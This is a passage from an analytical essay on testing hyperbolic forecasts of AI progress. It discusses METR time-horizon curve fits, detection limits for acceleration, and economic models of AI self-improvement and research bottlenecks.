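To be testable, a forecast must state the range of sizes over which the model applies, such as "from 3 to 6 billion people." A limit like "until the singularity gets close" can be stretched to fit almost any result.

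A hyperbolic forecast also needs an expected breaking point, with a cause that people can observe separately from the curve. Without a named cause, forecasters can claim that any slowdown is the one they expected. In 1960, a forecaster could have said that the population curve would hold until rising incomes led families to have fewer children, and could then have watched birth rates country by country. If growth had slowed while birth rates stayed high, the forecast would have been wrong.

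The forecaster should choose a rival curve at the same time, because a forecast can look accurate when there is nothing to compare it with. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* compares its hyperbolas with data from a few recent years. For the world economy, the curve gives growth of about 3.6% a year, against an actual 3%. For population, it gives an increase of about 120 million a year, while the average from 2020 to 2023 was about 75 million. The paper treats both results as agreement, but the population figure is 60% too high. The population had been growing by roughly 80 million a year, so a forecaster who repeated that number would have been much closer.

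Finally, the forecast has to give values for the years before the break, and the 1960 curve shows which values are worth giving. The original formula started 7% below the true population, so the table scales the whole curve to start at 3.02 billion in 1960. It compares the scaled curve with an exponential that starts from the same figure and grows at the 1950s rate of 1.82% a year. Populations are in billions.

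| Year | Actual | Corrected hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 4.31 | 4.35 |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.48 | 5.21 |

The exponential is slightly closer to the actual population each time, but the two curves never differ by more than about 5%, so population size is a poor way to distinguish them. The growth rate is a much better one. For the 1980s, the hyperbola implied growth of 2.41% a year and the exponential 1.82%, and the actual rate was 1.81%. A hyperbolic forecast confined to the range from 3 to 6 billion, with growth rates stated in advance, would have clearly failed by 1990. That was 36 years before the singularity date, when the total population was still above the original curve.

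Ord does not make this kind of forecast for AI, because his paper is about which kinds of growth are possible. To turn his defence into a forecast, a forecaster would have to choose a measure of AI ability and name the levels between which its growth rate should keep rising. The forecaster would also have to say how much faster than an exponential the measure should grow between those levels, and what should eventually stop that growth.

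## Whether data can tell a hyperbola from other curves

Forecasters extrapolate the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, more often than any other measure of AI ability. People have fitted exponentials, hyperbolas and S-curves to it and drawn opposite conclusions about the next few years, so it is a good case for examining how well data can distinguish between these curves.

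### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives each AI model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results:

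s = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here s is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and b are constants for each model. When t equals h, s is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The constant b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As METR (2026) notes, rearranging gives the horizon for any success rate s, which is h(1/s − 1)^(1/b). If b is 1, for instance, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

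METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

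### Where the measurements stand at the end of 2026

For most of 2026, METR was short of difficult tasks. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would take to do them instead of measuring it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR staff publicly urged caution about the figure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

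On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the exponential trend continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours), and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit applied to the old suite, so it doesn't rule out the 40-hour figure.

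METR's time horizons are much less certain than their trend. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The error in the horizons should matter less for comparing curves, because the comparison depends mainly on doubling times. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to its faster experts, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

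### A hyperbola against an exponential

In 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong argued that the time horizons were following a hyperbola. The idea came from physics, where some quantities grow without limit as a material approaches a critical point. The contributor fitted

H = C/(t* − t)^q

where H is the horizon, t* is the singularity date, and C and q are constants. This has the same form as the 1960 population formula, so q = 1 means p = 2, and a larger q means a p closer to 1. With q = 2, the hyperbola's total squared error was 0.21, against 1.29 for an exponential. That looked like strong evidence for a singularity within about a year.

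Another contributor read the published code and found that the program fitted the two curves in different ways. For the hyperbola, it minimised the errors in the horizons in hours. For the exponential, it fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which minimises proportional errors. It then scored both curves by their errors in hours, which only the hyperbola's fit had minimised.

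Refitting the exponential to the raw hours cut its error from 1.29 to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's 0.209. The exponential also fitted better when the critic fitted both curves to logarithms, where the hyperbola's total error was about 6.9. The original author checked the code, agreed that it was wrong, and put a correction at the top of the post. The result matches METR's 2025 paper, in which Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted much better than either.

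The choice of error measure matters because the horizons cover such a wide range. Suppose a curve misses an early model's one-minute horizon and a recent model's two-hour horizon by 20% each, or 12 seconds and 24 minutes. After squaring, the recent model counts 14,400 times as much as the early one, so a fit to raw hours depends almost entirely on the last few models. A curve that bends sharply at the end can then score best even if it fits the first five years very poorly. If the curve is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons instead, the two misses count equally.

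For time horizons, it is better to fit the logarithms, because the uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. Nobody can measure a 12-hour horizon to within a few minutes. But fitting the logarithms gives a lot of weight to models from 2019 and 2020, which may have little to do with how AI is improving now. Forecasters should therefore report fits to both the logarithms and the raw horizons.

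### How the fitted curves fared

More than a year has passed since the dispute, so we can check the fits against later models. The original author thought values of q above about 3 were implausible, partly because the corresponding exponents in physics are usually close to 1. The table uses the original post's singularity dates and the critic's corrected exponential. Its hyperbolic values are based on a work month of 167 hours.

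| Curve | Early February 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6 hours | 24 hours | none |
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | infinite | infinite | 6 November 2025 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 21 hours | infinite | 6 May 2026 |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 10 hours | infinite | 15 November 2026 |
| Hyperbola, q = 5 | 7.4 hours | 120 hours | 11 December 2027 |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about 40 hours | – |

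In February 2026 the hyperbola with q = 3 was the closest to the measurement. The one with q = 2 was further off than the exponential in hours but slightly closer in proportion, although it had fitted the earlier data worse. By late November all three of the curves that the author considered plausible had passed their singularity dates, with the horizon at about a working week. The data have therefore refuted them. (The last date fell two days after the one von Foerster and colleagues had chosen for world population.)

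The data have not ruled out the hyperbola with q = 5. It gives a time horizon of 55 hours for mid-September, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use, while the exponential gives 17 hours. If METR's figure of about 40 hours could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, it is consistent with both curves.

Larger values of q are even harder to refute. The growth rate on these curves is q/(t* − t), so for a given growth rate today, a larger q means a later singularity. At the growth rate of the corrected exponential, q = 40 would put the singularity about 22 years away, and the curve would look like an exponential until close to that date. The original author had found that the fit kept improving until q reached 40. This was already a sign that an exponential suited the data better, much as Pedersen's fits improved when t* moved further into the future.

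### Whether the doubling time is still shrinking

The critic's exponential was also too low, because growth had sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This shortening is consistent with hyperbolic growth.

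On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero. A line through 185 days in mid-2024 and 110 days in mid-2026 reaches zero in mid-2029, which corresponds to a p of about 1.15. But the figures could also mean that the doubling time fell once, around 2024, and has been steady since. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 110 days, the same as the November figure.

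The post attributes the change to the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November results show no slowdown so far.

Two exponentials joined at a single change of pace fit the earlier years somewhat better than a hyperbola. The hyperbola's doubling time falls in a straight line, which puts it at about 300 days in mid-2021, much longer than the historical 210. Nagy and colleagues similarly found that two joined exponentials scored slightly better than a hyperbola for most computing trends. The evidence is weak in both cases, and the METR doubling times come from different versions of its suite. The curves should be easier to tell apart a year from now, because by mid-2027 the hyperbola requires a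 doubling time of roughly 70 days, while the joined exponentials keep it at 110.

The scale can also create or hide an acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easier than it looked, but leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this flat stretch can't explain the fast growth since then.

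The small number of tasks is another problem. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. A company that happened to train its model on similar problems could have changed the apparent trend.

### An S-curve with its inflection point in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues for the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. The paper's fit, which is the Wharton fit that Alexander cited against forecasts of an early levelling-off, covers 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best-fitting logistic curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

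The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the raw horizons, while METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms. The LessWrong dispute involved the same mismatch, with a hyperbola in place of the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch prevents a direct comparison of the two curves.

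Later models do not fit the S-curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can hardly be above five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, was already at about five hours. Even the lower end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about eight times the ceiling.

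The paper's more elaborate model has held up better. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from learning to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection point. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for basic training and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

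Horizons were still doubling every few months in November 2026, which does not support this model, but five months is a short test. The model also allows a new breakthrough to add another S-curve. As with the theory of innovating cities, supporters could explain continued growth by saying that such a breakthrough must have occurred.

Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that data alone cannot rule out either continued growth or a plateau. They were right that those forecasts are fragile, but their own curve is at least as fragile. METR explains that it doesn't fit a logistic curve because, when the data cover only the rising part, small changes in them produce very different ceilings. A hyperbola's singularity date has the same weakness because it also lies beyond the data.

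The critic in the LessWrong dispute had the same problem. After correcting the exponential, the critic fitted two more curves to the same points. A double exponential, which grows much faster in later years, looked almost identical and had a very similar error. An S-curve with more adjustable constants had a lower error than the exponential and predicted much slower growth. The curves that best fitted the past data therefore gave very different forecasts.

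Over shorter periods, the choice of curve mattered less than the growth rate. In January 2026 Cotra extended the trend since 2019 and got a horizon of slightly under 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up recently, and gave a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. The November figure is near the top of that range. An exponential that starts at five hours for Opus 4.5 and grows tenfold a year reaches 50 hours a year later, which is reasonably close to the November figure.

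### Other measures of AI progress

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons vary widely between fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score.

Such an index has an arbitrary zero point, so the exponent p has no definite value for it. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the percentage growth rate would fall and a forecaster would fit a different p, even though no AI model had changed.

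Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. The claim that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for ability, so the shape of the curve depends partly on the test. Time horizons have a natural zero and a familiar unit, so they suit the growth equation better than an index does. But a forecast that they will grow hyperbolically is only about the lengths of tasks, which could accelerate without anything else accelerating.

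### How long an ideal observer would have to wait

Better data would help, but there is a limit to how early even perfect data can reveal an acceleration. Li and colleagues calculate this limit for an observer with unrealistically good information. In their model, AI improves in separate steps of equal size that arrive at random times. Under steady growth, the average wait for the next improvement stays the same. Under hyperbolic growth, each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by e^ℓ, so the waits tend to get shorter. The observer knows the starting rate and the value of ℓ, sees exactly when each improvement arrives, and only has to decide whether growth is steady or hyperbolic.

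The evidence builds up slowly at first, because the two processes are nearly the same at the start. After k improvements, the logarithms of their rates differ by kℓ. The evidence from each wait is roughly proportional to the square of that difference, so after n improvements the total is roughly proportional to

ℓ²(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3

To be reasonably sure, the observer needs this total to reach a fixed amount. The number of improvements required, n*, is therefore proportional to the cube root of 1/ℓ². For small ℓ the full result is

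n* ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on how much error the observer will accept. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, z is 1.645 and n* is about 3.19/ℓ^(2/3). If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

Li and colleagues illustrate the law with p = 1.39, the value they use throughout. If each improvement doubles capability, it multiplies the rate at which improvements arrive by 2^0.39, an increase of about 31%. The formula gives between seven and eight improvements, while an exact calculation gives nine, because ℓ is not very small here. At the start, the singularity is 19 months away on average. The ninth improvement arrives after 17.3 months on average, leaving 1.7 months, or under 9% of the initial expected wait. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the improvements.

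| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Growth in capability by then | Average time elapsed | Average time left | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

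The observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left if progress comes in many small steps, but only near the end if it comes in a few big ones. Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research, because the size of an "improvement" in this model doesn't correspond directly to anything measurable. METR's chart is more like the lower rows, since it records occasional releases of new AI models rather than the many small advances inside the companies that built them.

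Real forecasters are also worse off than the ideal observer. Someone who doesn't know the starting rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If ℓ is also unknown, no fixed number is enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to notice in that many steps. The observer in the model also has only two possibilities to consider, whereas a forecaster looking at METR's chart has to consider S-curves, double exponentials and changes of pace as well. But the limit applies only to someone who has nothing but the arrival times. A person working inside an AI company might recognise an acceleration sooner from other evidence, such as how much of the research AI systems are doing.

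Even an observer who is certain that growth is hyperbolic, and knows p exactly, can't predict the date of the singularity closely. If each improvement is a doubling, the singularity is 19 months away on average. But because the waits between improvements are random, there is a 5% chance that it comes within 9.7 months and a 5% chance that it takes more than 31.9. As the singularity approaches, the range narrows in months, but the standard deviation stays at about 37% of the expected remaining time.

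### What lies beyond the last measurement

Ord identifies a limit that no improvement in data could remove. Suppose growth depends only on the current level, so that dA/dt = f(A) for some function f. The time to reach infinity is then the same kind of sum as before, with f(A) in place of kA^p:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to ∞

Measurements can only show f up to the highest level that AI has reached. The sum up to that level is the time that has already passed, so it is always finite. Whether the total is finite depends entirely on the rest of the sum, where there are no measurements.

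Functions that are hard to distinguish over the measured range can behave very differently beyond it. Ord's example is f(A) = A log(A). The proportional growth rate is then log(A), which keeps rising, so A grows faster than any exponential. But A follows a double exponential, which stays finite at every finite time. If the logarithm is raised to any power above 1, even 1.01, A becomes infinite in finite time.

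Suppose the true growth rate of a quantity A is 0.1 log(A) a year, using the natural logarithm. As A rises from 10 to 1,000, its growth rate goes from 23% to 69% a year. A hyperbola with p = 1.24 matches both rates and differs from the true rate by at most 16% in between, which is too little to detect in measurements as noisy as METR's. But the hyperbola becomes infinite about six years after it reaches 1,000, when the true curve has reached only about 320,000.

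A record of steady exponential growth can't exclude a singularity either. Take the equation

dA/dt = 0.1A(1 + A/10,000)

and start from A = 1. The growth rate begins at 10% a year, and when A reaches 100, after 46 years, it is still only 10.1%. Anyone with data up to that point would find an excellent exponential and no trace of acceleration. The quantity becomes infinite 46 years later. Yakovenko's equation for early population growth has this form.

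## Whether the technology has the feedback the curve assumes

Measurements can't show how a technology will grow beyond the highest level it has reached, so a hyperbolic forecast needs another reason to expect growth to keep accelerating. For AI, the usual reason is that AI systems can do AI research. Computer scientists put this idea into equations in the 1980s, long before any AI system could do research, and economists have since added several ways it could fail.

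### The first models of self-improving computers

Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they are trying to improve, and a computer that is twice as fast lets them do twice as much research in a year. If they need two years to double the speed of computers, they need one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

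so speed becomes infinite after four years. The doubling time halves whenever speed doubles, which means that p = 2.

People usually credit this argument to Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, actually described a more detailed process. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the number of computer scientists stays the same. Once AI systems can solve problems as well as people, money can buy more computer scientists. Let c be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If R is the rate of spending on AI, then

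dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

where A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.173, which gives the four-year halving when c is 1. When AI has doubled the community, costs halve every two years. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives Rx in terms of c, and therefore

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c the squared term dominates, so p is again 2. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy AI equal to the entire human community, and c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. This takes 11.11 years with R = 0.1 and 21.51 years with R = 0.01, so spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long.

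Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would then cost $100 million in 2025, and if $10 million a year were spent from then on, his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down. He forecast instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, so he was already using the curve over a limited range.

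He also identified his weakest assumption, which was that engineers would keep discovering new technologies. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because they had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. For technologies nobody had yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". In his equations, ideas never get harder to find, so a community of a given size always improves computers by the same percentage a year, however good the computers already are.

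The roboticist Hans Moravec started from knowledge instead of money. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new unit of knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate equal to their speed, then dV/dt = V², and the curve has a singularity. If people and computers both contribute, dW/dt = 1 + V and

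dV/dt = V + V²

This equation has the same form as Yakovenko's for early population growth. While V is small, people do nearly all the work, so decades of steady progress by human engineers would not rule out a later singularity.

Moravec thought that V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He tried weaker versions. If speed is simply proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is W², and the singularity returns. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced all this with the growth equation used here, with an exponent of (n + 1)/n. Starting from 1, the solution is

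x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n

which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives t = 1 and an exponent of 1.1 gives t = 10. He was surprised that an exponent of only 2 was enough. In fact, any exponent above 1 is.

Kurzweil objected that such an exponent is hard to justify on theoretical grounds. In his own model, knowledge and technology drive each other, but the resources for computing grow exponentially for outside reasons. Sandberg points out that if knowledge also increased those resources, the model would have a singularity. So the two men disagreed mainly about which quantities belong in the feedback loop.

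Others thought the equations left out too much. In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney argued that diminishing returns would set in and that coordinating more and more computers would waste effort. Someone replied that a more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

### Adding the difficulty of new ideas

That economic research supplies the modern version of the model. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

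dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

One model gives technology a proportional growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β), where A is the level of technology, L is research labour and δ sets the pace. The exponent λ is the return to labour. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is below 1, they make less than twice the progress because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1 and the number of researchers is constant, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. Solomonoff's equation for computing power is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

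With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, growth is therefore slower than exponential. This is where the feedback comes in. Suppose AI systems can do all the research, and let A measure their efficiency, meaning the amount of research they do with a given amount of computing power C. Then

L = CA

If C stays constant, putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

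so p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Better technology adds researchers, and the extra researchers must more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next idea. Kremer's model of population has a similar structure, with people in place of AI systems.

The letter r can be confusing because Ord and some others use it for the exponent p. The two are related by p − 1 = β(r − 1), so they are equal only when β = 1 or when both equal 1. The difference is easy to miss with the best-known values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, because r and p are then both about 1.39. A calculation in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, starts from λ = 0.4 and r = 1.25, which gives β = 0.32 and p = 1.08. Anyone who mistook 1.25 for the exponent would calculate a time to the singularity about a third as long as it should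 be.

The comparison also shows that r alone does not determine the date of the singularity. The two ratios, 1.39 and 1.25, are fairly close, but for the same starting growth rate, the singularity is almost five times further away with p = 1.08 than with p = 1.39.

Ord adds that this model describes more and more copies of equally clever researchers rather than growing intelligence, so he calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff had made the related point that he expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the research, because its parts could share ideas far more easily than separate people can.

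Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sees the same simplification as a reason for caution. If only the total amount of labour matters, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. A larger workforce of mediocre AI researchers might therefore achieve less than the equation predicts.

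### How researchers estimate the returns ratio

There is a quick way to estimate r if technology and research labour have both grown at steady rates. The growth rate of A stays constant only when the rise in L^λ exactly offsets the rise in A^β. So λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of A, and

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of research labour)

Tadepalli applies this to recent AI. He estimates that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07. The efficiency figure combines four estimates, three of which are for training models. The fourth is the most relevant because it measures how much less computing power a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. Used alone, it would give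 an r of about 1.36.

Tadepalli compares his result with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025). The ranges in the table are a mix of 90% and 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
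| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but the estimate for chess is below 1, and only one range lies entirely above it. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) use a model in which r for software is only one of several quantities that matter, so they don't add another value to the list.

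The values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 come from GovAI, which averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across three fields of AI research. Li and colleagues adopted these values, along with a 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09. That interval matches the one for computer vision, an odd choice for a paper about AI systems that are mostly language models. A log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of r follows a bell curve) fitted to this interval gives a 74% chance that r is above 1, compared with 97% when fitted to the interval for language models.

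A λ of 1.40 is also strange, since it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. In Jones's theory λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. Historical data determine the ratio λ/β much better than either number separately. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ to 1 lowers p from 1.39 to 1.28. In Li and colleagues' illustration, that moves the singularity from about 17 months away to about 23.

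The measurements behind these estimates are rough. Ho and Whitfill count research labour as the number of people who have published papers in a field. If researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed and their number grew faster, then labour grew faster than the count shows and r is lower than estimated. GovAI identifies a more serious bias in the same direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from larger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high levels of computing power but fairly small ones at low levels. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which biases them in the other direction.

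GovAI uses its values to forecast over a limited range. Each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 31% faster, so progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, this happens after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The forecast assumes that the equation holds while efficiency rises about 370-fold, which is a strong assumption but far weaker than assuming infinite growth.

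Automation could still cause a dramatic burst of progress if r were below 1, even though growth would not be hyperbolic. GovAI estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That is equivalent to a workforce of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with thousands of human researchers today. Suppose automation increased research labour only a hundredfold, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1. Progress would immediately become 40 times faster. It would then slow with each doubling of efficiency, but would take nearly 27 doublings to return to its old pace.

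### An infinite average wait

Li and colleagues prove that if r might be arbitrarily close to 1, the expected waiting time until the singularity is infinite, even if we know that r is above 1 and that the singularity is therefore certain to come.

The reason is the formula for the time to the singularity, t* = 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the starting growth rate. At the rate they use, the singularity is 17 months away if p − 1 is 0.39, about five years away if it is 0.1, 54 years away if it is 0.01 and 540 years away if it is 0.001. If p − 1 is equally likely to take any small value, it is a tenth as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, but the waits are ten times longer, so both ranges add the same amount to the average wait. The same is true of each smaller range, and there are infinitely many of them above zero, so the average wait is infinite.

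A short wait is still more likely than a long one. If r is above 1, the interval for computer vision gives a median wait of 17.3 months for a singularity, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. There is also a 26% chance that r is below 1 and no singularity occurs, which lowers the overall chance of reaching one within 17.3 months to about 37%. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, and they measure the wait from the point when AI does all the research.

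So such a model has no average singularity date for a forecaster to report. A simulation produces one only because it stops after a finite number of draws or cuts off the longest waits. The median date and the chance of a singularity by a given year are still meaningful.

### When labour is not the bottleneck

The model so far treats labour as the only important input to research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that this assumption makes growth forecasts too optimistic, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

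How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes this with σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by designing better experiments, and the condition for hyperbolic growth is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits research however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since even a constant number of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

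In between, at σ = 1, only the share of research that depends on labour contributes to the feedback loop. If γ is the share that depends on computing power, the condition for hyperbolic growth becomes (1 − γ)λ > β. If GovAI's λ of 1.40 is the return to labour and computing power together, a γ of 28% would be enough to rule out hyperbolic growth.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that computing power and labour can easily replace each other. But leading models also grew, so experiments on nearly full-size models needed more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of such experiments it allows,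 their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two results support opposite conclusions, and the second is less reliable. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they use for training, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show how companies adjust that number.

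Researchers could ease the bottleneck by learning from small experiments. If they can extrapolate from models a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But a fixed factor only raises the limit, and for hyperbolic growth, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves either, because they reduce the compute needed for each experiment but increase the size of the models to be tested in the same proportion.

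Tasks that AI can't do are another possible bottleneck, as Thorstad argued. Tadepalli models research as many tasks, all necessary, of which AI can do a growing share. In this model the feedback doesn't require full automation, but the share of tasks left to people has to shrink quickly enough, and AI has to become efficient quickly enough at the tasks it can already do. Each condition has its own ratio, which must be above 1. If AI became more efficient but took on no new tasks, the work left to people would eventually hold up the research. If it took on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power would be spread over more and more work.

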